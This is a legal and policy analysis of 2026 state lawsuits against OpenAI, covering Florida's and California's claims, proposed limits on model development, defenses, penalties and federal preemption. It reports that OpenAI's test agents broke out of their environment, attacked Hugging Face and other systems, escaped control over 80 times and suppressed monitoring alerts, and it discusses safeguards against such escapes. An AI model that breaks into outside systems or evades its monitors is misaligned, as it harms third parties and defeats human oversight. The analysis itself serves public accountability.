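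A state could reduce the conflict of interest by publishing each company's proposals and keeping its own task-force staff out of investigations of those companies. It could also invite independent engineers to comment on the proposed safeguards before adopting them.

### Can a state office judge frontier AI?

Attorneys general may well be unable to judge how companies develop frontier AI. The technology changes faster than most lawsuits move, and developers do not fully understand their own models. Even OpenAI's employees missed the significance of an early warning before the Hugging Face attack. A few state lawyers with less information could easily misread such evidence. They might blame a company for a danger nobody could have foreseen, or demand a precaution that slows useful research without making it safer.

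Low pay makes the problem worse. California's SB 53 request averages $275,000 per position, including benefits, other overhead and any consultants. Leading AI companies can offer experienced engineers much more.

The usual reply is that courts already decide cases about drugs, cars and finance even though the judges aren't chemists, engineers or bankers. Each side hires experts and questions the other side's. A California judge can also appoint a neutral expert under section 730 of the state's Evidence Code.

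States have handled technically demanding investigations before. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of more than 22 million public comments to federal regulators about internet rules were fake. The investigation had to rely on data analysis because lawyers could not have established this by reading comments one at a time. Such cases show what technical skills make possible, but not how much better an office performs after hiring engineers.

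The comparison with drugs and cars has an important weakness, because in those industries a specialist agency usually writes standards and collects evidence before an attorney general gets involved. Food and Drug Administration scientists review a medicine before anyone can sell it, and manufacturers pay fees that help fund the reviews. Volkswagen had broken a numerical pollution limit, and California had regulators who could measure the emissions. Frontier AI has no comparable binding technical standards, so an expert in an AI case would have to argue about what a careful company would have done. Only a few companies do similar work, and many of the best-qualified witnesses have worked for one of them.

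How much technical expertise an office needs depends on what it is trying to judge. It needs relatively little to decide whether a company broke a promise or ignored its own rules. California's complaint, for example, alleges in part that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies. Judging whether a test environment was secure enough is harder, but many computer-security experts outside the AI industry could help.

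The doubts about competence are most convincing when a state wants to limit how capable a model may become or decide when training must stop. Experts disagree about where those limits should be, so hiring more of them would not give an attorney general a clear answer.

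## State lawsuits against OpenAI and the court orders they seek

Twelve states had sued OpenAI by late November 2026. Eleven of them complain mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, while California's suit concerns how OpenAI tests models before public release. Florida and California have also asked the courts for a binding limit on how OpenAI develops new models, which neither the 2025 agreements nor the warning letters produced.

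| Date in 2026 | State | Attorney general's party | Main complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | Florida | Republican | OpenAI sold an unsafe chatbot and hid the risks |
| 14 October | Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Republican | ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults |
| 14 October | Arizona | Democratic | The same |
| 23 October | Texas | Republican | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe without adequate guardrails |
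| 16 November | California | Democratic | OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly |
| 17 November | Oregon | Democratic | OpenAI did not disclose serious safety problems |

Nine of the twelve attorneys general are Republicans. The two who sued Elon Musk's companies over Grok in November, in Oregon and Virginia, are Democrats. These numbers are too small to infer much about partisan motives, and demands on OpenAI do not split neatly by party, since a Florida Republican and a California Democrat both want a judge to control its research. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

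### Florida's suit

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four rely on the state's consumer-protection law, and the others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Three lawyers from the private firm Keller Postman joined the state's own lawyers in the case.

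Uthmeier's lawyers compare OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's behavior. One campaign showed a family using ChatGPT to run a 2,000-acre farm, and a LinkedIn post told parents that it "helps keep teens safe by default". The lawyers allege that the advertisements left out ChatGPT's errors, and that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could encourage self-harm and compulsive use. Unlike California, they also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because they believe he personally chooses which ChatGPT features go into production.

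OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court. It argued that the case was federal because one of the state's counts relies on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on collecting data from children under 13, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026). Florida's lawyers had expected this argument and had written in the complaint that they were making no federal claims and cited COPPA only as evidence of what Florida law treats as unfair. In July they called OpenAI's position "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026).

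The federal court sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). It had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge also rejected complete preemption, a rare doctrine under which a federal law covers a subject so fully that any claim about it counts as federal. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it suggests that a state can base its claims on a federal standard and still keep the case in state court. OpenAI still gained time, because the suit was more than three months old when it returned to Highlands County.

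### Florida's motion to stop new models

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state judge for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he wants to stop OpenAI from:

- developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
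- collecting data from Florida children under 13 without written notice
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, or failing to warn about them
- claiming human attributes for ChatGPT that it does not have
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

Only the first item would limit development, and Uthmeier had not asked for it in June. Since then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Altman had publicly supported slowing frontier development. Uthmeier called his motion a rare case in which the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction against them, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

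That overstates what Altman had endorsed, since someone can agree that the industry should slow down together without agreeing that OpenAI should stop while its competitors continue. A company spokesperson said OpenAI wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*.

Three days before the motion, OpenAI had also announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause makes a temporary order seem less urgent, but OpenAI will decide when its safeguards are good enough, and Uthmeier wants someone independent to decide that.

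To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff must normally show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that no other remedy would be adequate and that the order serves the public interest. Uthmeier has better evidence for the product safeguards than for the development limit. His motion cites the Hugging Face attack, attempted hacks of US government sites and a break-in at an Australian health department, the Free Press Journal reported. None of these specifically targeted Florida. The agents' escape also happened after he filed his complaint, so he may have to amend it before a judge will restrict testing because of the attack.

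After the motion, FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the judge had not yet decided. *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's technology policy database, lists the case as under deliberation.

### California's suit and its choice of laws

Like Florida, the eight states that sued on 14 October are mainly trying to change ChatGPT. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI answered their accusations about delusions, medical advice and violence by saying it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model. Some of the eight reportedly also want restrictions on self-improving models, which help build their own successors.

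California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit covers a narrower subject and makes only two legal claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His lawyers argue that OpenAI misled people about its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission, according to IBTimes UK. The second claim is public nuisance.

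Neither claim depends on OpenAI's charitable status, so Bonta does not have to prove that the nonprofit's directors breached their duties. The California Department of Justice's complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, and the opening pages do not mention the 2025 memorandum.

The choice has other advantages for Bonta. He can directly sue the company that ran the tests, whereas only the nonprofit signed the memorandum. He can ask for a penalty for each violation, which the memorandum does not provide for. He can also use the same theory against Anthropic or Google, which no charity controls. He loses little by leaving out charity law, since the memorandum reserves his right to use it later.

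Bonta wants penalties from the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, which is awkward because the Foundation is a charity whose assets he supervises. A judge could avoid most of this problem by making the company pay.

### What the states have to prove

Deception about safety is probably the easiest claim to prove. In Florida, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state must therefore find a statement specific enough to be false. A judge might treat OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as an aspiration. The promise that ChatGPT keeps teens safe by default is easier to test against what ChatGPT told teens.

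Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than it looks. Its lawyers cite a study that found errors in about 45 percent of answers to questions about world events, but the study covered several chatbots, so the figure is not specific to ChatGPT. California may find it easier to compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises, because the company's records should show how closely it supervised its experiments.

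A practice can be unfair without involving a false statement. Under one test that Florida's lawyers cite, the practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The last requirement is the hardest to prove because OpenAI can point to hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes. But the states can compare ChatGPT with the same chatbot minus one feature, such as a tendency to prolong conversations, which is much easier to win than a comparison with no chatbot at all.

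OpenAI's leaders also argue that broad access makes society safer. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safeguards to the seat belts and better roads that made driving safer without stopping people from driving. The comparison does little to help OpenAI in the California case, because the public had no access to the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face.

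Florida's consumer law also applies only to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. That list does not include training a model in a laboratory, so Uthmeier would probably have to rely on nuisance or negligence for the limit he seeks on development.

A product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Florida argues that OpenAI's product is defective on both grounds. It also argues that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design, but one of its examples, that OpenAI should have kept its safety research teams, is a complaint about management rather than design. A judge would want to know which feature OpenAI could have changed and how many injuries the change would have prevented.

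Florida must first show that ChatGPT is a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this in its defense of private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Product liability law developed around physical goods, while ChatGPT generates different text for each user. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando let product claims against Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. Under that distinction, Florida would have a stronger claim against ChatGPT's memory or engagement features than against any particular answer.

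Causation is even harder to prove when another person commits the crime. In one of the shooting cases, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the company was still asking for dismissal on 25 November. Florida's negligence and product counts could face the same problem. The state's deception counts should not, since it can prove that an advertisement was misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused a death.

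The claim that **testing caused a nuisance** is the least familiar of the four. In California, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta's lawyers argue that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society, IBTimes UK reported. The Hugging Face attack mainly hurt one company, so Bonta has to rely on the other incidents and the risk of worse ones to show a public injury.

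California's courts have been fairly receptive to nuisance claims. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Oklahoma's supreme court, by contrast, threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, reasoning that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Florida's nuisance count is open to a similar objection because it concerns ChatGPT's marketing and sale. Bonta's claim concerns an activity and more closely resembles old cases about people who stored explosives near their neighbors.

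OpenAI could argue that nobody expected its agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings may weaken its defense, because a company can foresee a type of accident without predicting how it will happen.

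### Could a judge enforce a limit on development?

Product safeguards are fairly easy to write into a court order. A state official can test whether they work by opening a ChatGPT account and posing as a 13-year-old. OpenAI can also apply different settings in different states, although it would have to work out where its users are.

Development limits are harder, and the first difficulty is the wording. A Florida injunction must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. The phrase "independent third-party guardrails and approval" doesn't specify who the third party is, what standard it applies or whether a small update counts as a new model. A judge could leave these questions to the third party, which could then stop a company's research without having to follow any published rule. Otherwise, the judge would have to write an AI safety standard using evidence from two opposing sets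 of experts.

A restriction on self-improving models would be harder to write. AI already writes code for its developers, so a ban on models that contribute to their successors could cover nearly all AI research. A narrower order could let AI propose changes but require a named employee to approve each major training run. But OpenAI could comply by having an employee approve runs without understanding them.

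California's request could lead to a more practical order because it starts from a particular failure. A judge could require OpenAI to:

1. Cut the test environment's connections to the public internet before removing a model's safeguards.
2. Hire an outside security firm to try to escape from the environment before each major round of tests.
3. Stop a test automatically when an agent contacts an outside system without permission.
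4. Report every such contact to the court's monitor within 24 hours.

These terms are illustrative, and the first would need exceptions because some research requires internet access. But a security engineer could check compliance with all four, and none would require the judge to decide how capable a model may become.

Supervision would need specialists, as it did in the antitrust case that the federal government and a group of states brought against Microsoft. A 2002 court order in that case created a committee of three software experts, paid for by Microsoft, with access to the company's source code. Parts of the order lasted until 2011. Monitoring an AI company would be harder. According to the complaint, as quoted by the Associated Press, OpenAI's agents have already suppressed monitoring alerts, and its later research found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A monitor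 who relied on OpenAI's logs could miss the most important incidents.

A state court with jurisdiction over a company can order it to act outside the state. California's courts can hear almost any claim against OpenAI because the company is based in San Francisco. Florida's courts can generally hear only claims related to what OpenAI does in Florida. Uthmeier can easily connect ChatGPT's sales to Florida, but he would struggle to connect a training run in another state.

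WLRN's list of the requested orders confines the restrictions on minors and children's data to Florida but puts no such limit on the ban on developing models. The Blaze's opinion piece *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) interpreted the motion as a threat to bar new models from Florida while existing ones stayed available. A judge may prefer that version because it is easier to defend. However, it would restrict sales rather than development, so OpenAI could continue risky experiments as long as it did not release the results in Florida.

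### OpenAI's defenses

Lawyers in one of the private shooting cases are already arguing about the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, a state cannot easily punish a company for them or keep them from teenagers. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors on First Amendment grounds. Florida's demand to ban minors from ChatGPT would face the same objection.

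The free-speech defense is weaker against the other claims. States can forbid misleading advertising, and the judge in the Character.AI case declined, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Breaking into someone else's server is not protected expression, so the defense is of little use to OpenAI in California.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for material that somebody else provides. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT rearranges what other people wrote. The states would reply that ChatGPT composes new answers, so OpenAI helps create them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023, during arguments in a case about YouTube's recommendations, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question. Section 230 has little to do with claims about OpenAI's own advertisements or its test environments.

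The Constitution limits a state's power to burden interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A rule about which chatbots a company may sell in Florida is much like that ban, but a rule about how the company trains models elsewhere is different because it would apply even if the company sold nothing in Florida. OpenAI's objection is therefore much stronger against Florida's development limit than against its product safeguards. The objection is also weaker against an order from a court in OpenAI's home state.

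OpenAI could raise a vagueness defense, arguing that a penalty would be unfair because no law told it how to isolate a test environment. Wyndham, a hotel company that hackers had broken into three times, made a similar argument when federal regulators alleged that its poor computer security was an unfair business practice. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2015, partly because a business can weigh the likely harm from poor security against the cost of improving it. OpenAI had written its own safety policies and warned about this type of attack, so it would have trouble claiming ignorance. The vagueness argument would be more convincing against an order that only told OpenAI to develop AI "safely".

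OpenAI's claim that California has singled it out is a weak legal defense, because officials may sue one company before others unless they choose it for an improper reason. TheWrap reported that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has also been examining Anthropic. In his motion, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier cites reports of tens of thousands of security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but he seeks an order against only OpenAI.

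The objection makes more sense as a criticism of the remedy. If a court stops only OpenAI, customers and researchers could move to a company with worse safeguards, and the public might be no safer. This is less of a problem for California's suit, because better isolation would take OpenAI some time and money but would not remove it from the market.

### How much could OpenAI have to pay?

Florida's law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation counts as willful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, for a combined $5,000 per violation if both the Foundation and the company are liable. The total depends mostly on what a judge counts as a violation.

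OpenAI was reportedly taking in $40 billion a year by August 2026, or about $110 million a day. The table uses the daily figure. The numbers of users and children are assumptions, although Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT.

| Case | Calculation | Total | OpenAI's revenue for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California counts 80 losses of control | 80 × $5,000 | $400,000 | 5 minutes |
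| California counts 1 million misled users | 1,000,000 × $5,000 | $5 billion | 46 days |
| Florida counts 20,000 children | 20,000 × $10,000 | $200 million | 2 days |
| Florida counts 1 million misled users | 1,000,000 × $10,000 | $10 billion | 91 days |
| Oregon gets the minimum it asks for | Its own figure | $2.035 billion | 19 days |

California could therefore prove its most alarming allegation, that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and still win only a tiny penalty if the judge counted each incident once. A large penalty would require counting the people OpenAI misled, so Bonta's lawyers have a financial reason to emphasize what OpenAI said about its tests, even though the danger came from the tests themselves.

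A California case against Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants illustrates how judges set penalties in practice. The company had left serious risks out of its marketing to doctors and patients. The trial judge counted about 275,000 violations and fined the company $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court reduced this to about $302 million by removing the penalties for sales representatives' conversations with doctors, because the state had not proved what the representatives had said.

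A penalty of that size would be less than three days of OpenAI's revenue. The case also shows why a judge is unlikely to multiply the maximum penalty by the number of users. California judges must consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was willful, and how much the defendant can afford, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. OpenAI's wealth would support a larger penalty than most companies would face, but the state would still have to show who saw each misleading statement.

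### Why an injunction may matter more

OpenAI could treat a penalty of even a few billion dollars as a cost of staying ahead, but it could not treat an order to stop certain tests that way. If an order delayed its next model by three months, competitors could use that time to win customers, and investors might value the company less. A fine punishes past conduct, while an injunction can also prevent an accident, which makes it more useful if the accident could be irreversible.

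The penalties for violating a California injunction are small for a company of OpenAI's size. A company that intentionally violates one under the Unfair Competition Law owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of continuing conduct counts as a separate violation. Defying the order for a full year would cost up to $2.19 million (365 × $6,000), or about half an hour of OpenAI's revenue. Most of the order's force comes from the judge's power to punish executives. A judge can hold them in contempt and, if they refuse to do something they are able to do, jail them until they comply. OpenAI would also have to explain its defiance to business customers and potential investors.

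An order's wording would affect how soon OpenAI had to comply. In California, an appeal generally suspends an injunction that requires a defendant to take action, but not one that only forbids something. An order to build a more secure test environment could therefore be suspended for a year or more during an appeal. If the court instead prohibited OpenAI from running hacking tests in its current environment, the order could take effect immediately, and OpenAI would have its own reasons to build a more secure environment quickly.

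The states may not need such an order if they can get similar terms in a settlement. OpenAI's engineers could help define terms such as "new model," "serious incident" and "adequate test environment" more precisely than a judge could alone. If the judge entered the settlement as a consent judgment, OpenAI would give up most of its chance to challenge the terms on appeal. Florida and California will have a stronger bargaining position if their judges first allow the claims about development to go forward.

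## State enforcement when federal agencies pull back

By late November 2026, twelve states had sued OpenAI, but no federal agency was known to have sued a frontier AI company over chatbot harms or unsafe testing. The Trump administration has repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has kept pursuing false claims about AI, and in autumn 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

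### Federal enforcement since January 2025

The FTC began a campaign against deceptive AI claims in September 2024, under President Biden, according to Everything-PR's *Operation AI Comply* (2026). It brought similar cases under President Trump. AccessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tools made websites meet accessibility guidelines, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but FTC investigators put the figure at 53 percent, the law firm Benesch reported. Workado must have evidence for such claims and report on its compliance for four years, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*.

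| Date | Federal action | Known result by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | FTC sues GrowthCave over false promises of income | Last defendants settle on 27 January 2026 |
| April 2025 | FTC acts against accessiBe | $1 million settlement |
| 2025 | FTC acts against Workado | Final order on accuracy claims |
| 25 August 2025 | FTC sues Air AI over promised business growth and earnings | Resolved in March 2026 |
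| 11 September 2025 | FTC opens an inquiry into companion chatbots | None |
| 22 December 2025 | FTC sets aside its 2024 order against Rytr | Rytr is free of the order |
| 30 September 2026 | FTC confirms an industry-wide AI investigation | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic by 15 October |
| By 6 November 2026 | Justice Department creates a task force on AI misuse | None |

The FTC's finished cases are mostly ordinary advertising cases against small companies. For example, GrowthCave's remaining defendants accepted a ban on selling business opportunities, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026). These cases give little indication of how the FTC would treat a large developer whose chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm.

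The FTC's clearest retreat is its decision to set aside its 2024 order against Rytr. The company sells an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, and the order banned Rytr from offering that service. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to look for old orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The two remaining commissioners, both Republicans on a commission with five seats, set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan.

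The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that the original complaint against Rytr did not identify any published false reviews or allege that Rytr knew its customers were deceiving people. Chairman Andrew Ferguson had argued in his 2024 dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters. The criticism of the evidence is reasonable, but the decision also gives AI developers an argument against states. Florida's consumer-protection law requires judges to give "great weight" to the FTC's interpretations of the federal statute. OpenAI could therefore cite the Rytr order when Florida tries to hold it responsible for what users do with ChatGPT.

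That argument has limits, because the commissioners accepted that a supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive people. They also promised to keep acting against companies that lie about what their AI can do, and Florida's claims about OpenAI's own advertisements clearly fall into that category.

The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots covered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. The FTC asked how the companies limited harm to children. It used a power to gather information for a study, which did not have to end in a lawsuit. More than a year later, the inquiry had produced no known public findings, while the states had moved from letters to subpoenas and then to court.

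The FTC's industry-wide investigation is a more serious effort. A senior FTC official confirmed it, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that Ferguson had begun the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and that the agency also expected to examine METR, a research group that tests AI models. Curi (2026) broke the news of the subpoenas in *Scoop* on 15 October, and the agency confirmed them to CBS News.

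Each FTC subpoena ran to more than 50 pages, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency asked for records about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to question senior executives. Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, which is close to California's position. However, he also sits on the White House's AI task force, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, so the president's policy could affect how far he goes.

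In November the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), but another of its task forces exists to challenge state AI laws. "Retreat" therefore describes the FTC's treatment of toolmakers and the administration's hostility to state statutes fairly well, but not the false advertising cases. Since October 2026, it has been too early to say whether the term applies to the frontier companies.

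### Why states can do much of the FTC's work

Every state has a consumer-protection statute, and many legislatures modeled theirs on the FTC Act. A state attorney general can often challenge the same advertisement or product feature that the FTC could, using similar legal tests.

States can also get penalties that the FTC usually cannot. The FTC generally can't collect a civil penalty for a company's first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has violated a specific rule, statute or earlier order, while California and Florida can seek a penalty for each violation the first time they sue a company. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's quickest way of recovering consumers' money in court.

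The offices are also politically independent of Washington. Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, but he cannot remove the attorneys general of California or Florida, though voters can. In November 2026 Democrats won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of those states have sued OpenAI, and their new attorneys general could change or drop the cases, but the other nine lawsuits would continue.

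State courts also give states an advantage because they make the final decision on what their state's consumer and nuisance laws mean. The US Supreme Court can overrule them only on federal questions, such as free speech or preemption (when federal law displaces state law).

### What states cannot replace

A state settlement normally binds only the company that signed it, whereas Congress can pass a law that covers every developer, and federal agencies can add detailed rules. Settlements with OpenAI would not restrict how Google tests its models, though Google might change its testing to avoid similar enforcement.

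States don't control exports of AI chips either, so an attorney general worried about who can train a dangerous model has no power comparable to the US Commerce Department's. Lau and colleagues report that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. In November the department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centers abroad.

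Federal agencies also have classified information that a state investigator can't demand. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the FBI might know long before California did. This gap matters less in a case about ChatGPT's advertising than in one about sabotage or espionage.

States can create uniform standards by copying each other's laws or jointly enforcing one settlement, but this is harder for them than for a federal agency. They have no shared laboratory, and no state can make the others accept its definition of a safe test environment.

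### What happened in privacy and lending

States have sometimes acted where the FTC did not, as they did over Google's location tracking. In August 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google stored people's locations even after they switched off a setting called Location History. Arizona sued Google in 2020 and settled for $85 million in October 2022. A month later, Google settled with 40 other states for $391.5 million and agreed to explain its tracking more clearly.

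That case shows that a coalition can investigate a large technology company's product and get both money and changes. The coalition's settlement came 51 months after the news report. At that pace, a case about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would end in October 2030. One successful case cannot show how often states step in when a federal agency does nothing.

Mortgage lending provides a better test, because federal regulators exempted some lenders from state laws and not others. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, freed them from many state laws against predatory lending. The economists Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar compared national banks in states with such laws to those in states without them. After the exemption, the first group made relatively more loans with prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for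 paying off a loan early. Where national banks had a large share of the market, lenders still subject to state law also turned to riskier terms.

State law had evidently been restraining the banks, and the federal regulator did not fill the gap. But those laws covered particular loan terms, whereas general consumer law is much less specific about what an AI company must do. Economists could also compare thousands of similar loans, while only a handful of companies make frontier models. The study shows what happens when states lose power, which is only indirect evidence of how well they would replace a federal agency. The finding about competition may apply best to AI, since AI developers also watch what their rivals can do without being penalized.

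These examples suggest that states can substitute for the FTC when a company misleads people about a widely used product. They provide little evidence about whether states can control research inside a laboratory, where the FTC has no established record either.

### How federal law could block the states

Congress can displace state law, but whether a federal statute displaces the general powers of a state attorney general depends on the statute's wording. In 1978, Congress barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. Several attorneys general later tried to use ordinary consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that they could not, even though those state laws did not mention airlines.

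In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), however, the Supreme Court allowed smokers to sue under Maine's general consumer law over advertisements for "light" cigarettes. Federal law barred state requirements "based on smoking and health" for cigarette advertising, but the Court held that Maine's rule against deception was a general duty and could still apply. A ban on state laws "relating to AI" could therefore endanger the suits against OpenAI, while a narrower ban on AI safety rules might not affect most of them.

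| Attempt | What happened | Would it reach consumer, charity or nuisance law? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it | Mostly not, if a state treated AI like comparable technology |
| Ban in the annual defense bill, late 2025 | Congress did not pass it | Unclear without a final text |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | The Justice Department joined the fight against at least two state statutes | Not directly |
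| FTC's proposed policy statement, July 2026 | The FTC is not known to have adopted it | Only in an unusual conflict |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it | Mostly not |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies' leaders signed it | No |

The first moratorium, part of the 2025 budget bill, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. The House version spared generally applicable laws if they treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. An ordinary false-advertising claim would probably have met that test. A nuisance claim over runaway agents would have been harder to defend, because OpenAI could have argued that no comparable technology existed. California and Delaware's power over OpenAI's nonprofit would probably have survived, since it concerns how a charity uses its property.

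A coalition of 37 attorneys general told House leaders that the moratorium would leave AI largely unregulated, according to State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs*. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Trump asked Congress to put a similar ban into the defense bill, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). The attorneys general's national association, NAAG (2025), reported that 36 attorneys general objected to this ban, citing scams, deepfakes and harmful chatbot conversations. Congress left the ban out of the bill.

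### The executive order and its task force

Trump then acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department on 11 December 2025 to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The department announced the task force to its employees on 9 January. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, Attorney General Pam Bondi planned to argue that state laws were unlawful, interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with federal rules.

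The DOJ's AI Litigation Task Force has to persuade a judge to block a state law because it cannot cancel one itself, according to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). It also cannot cite an act of Congress that expressly overrides state AI laws.

The Justice Department's first major case concerned Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the department joined two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The federal lawyers said the law required discrimination, partly because it exempted efforts to increase diversity. In May, before any judge ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices. The case probably added to the pressure to replace it, but legislators had already postponed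 the law once, months before Trump's order.

Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department supported xAI again in August, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude images of real people. Both cases are about statutes that mention AI. The discrimination argument from the Colorado case would not help against Oregon's or Virginia's consumer-protection suits over Grok's sexual images. The interstate-commerce argument could apply more widely, for example against a Florida order that controlled research in California.

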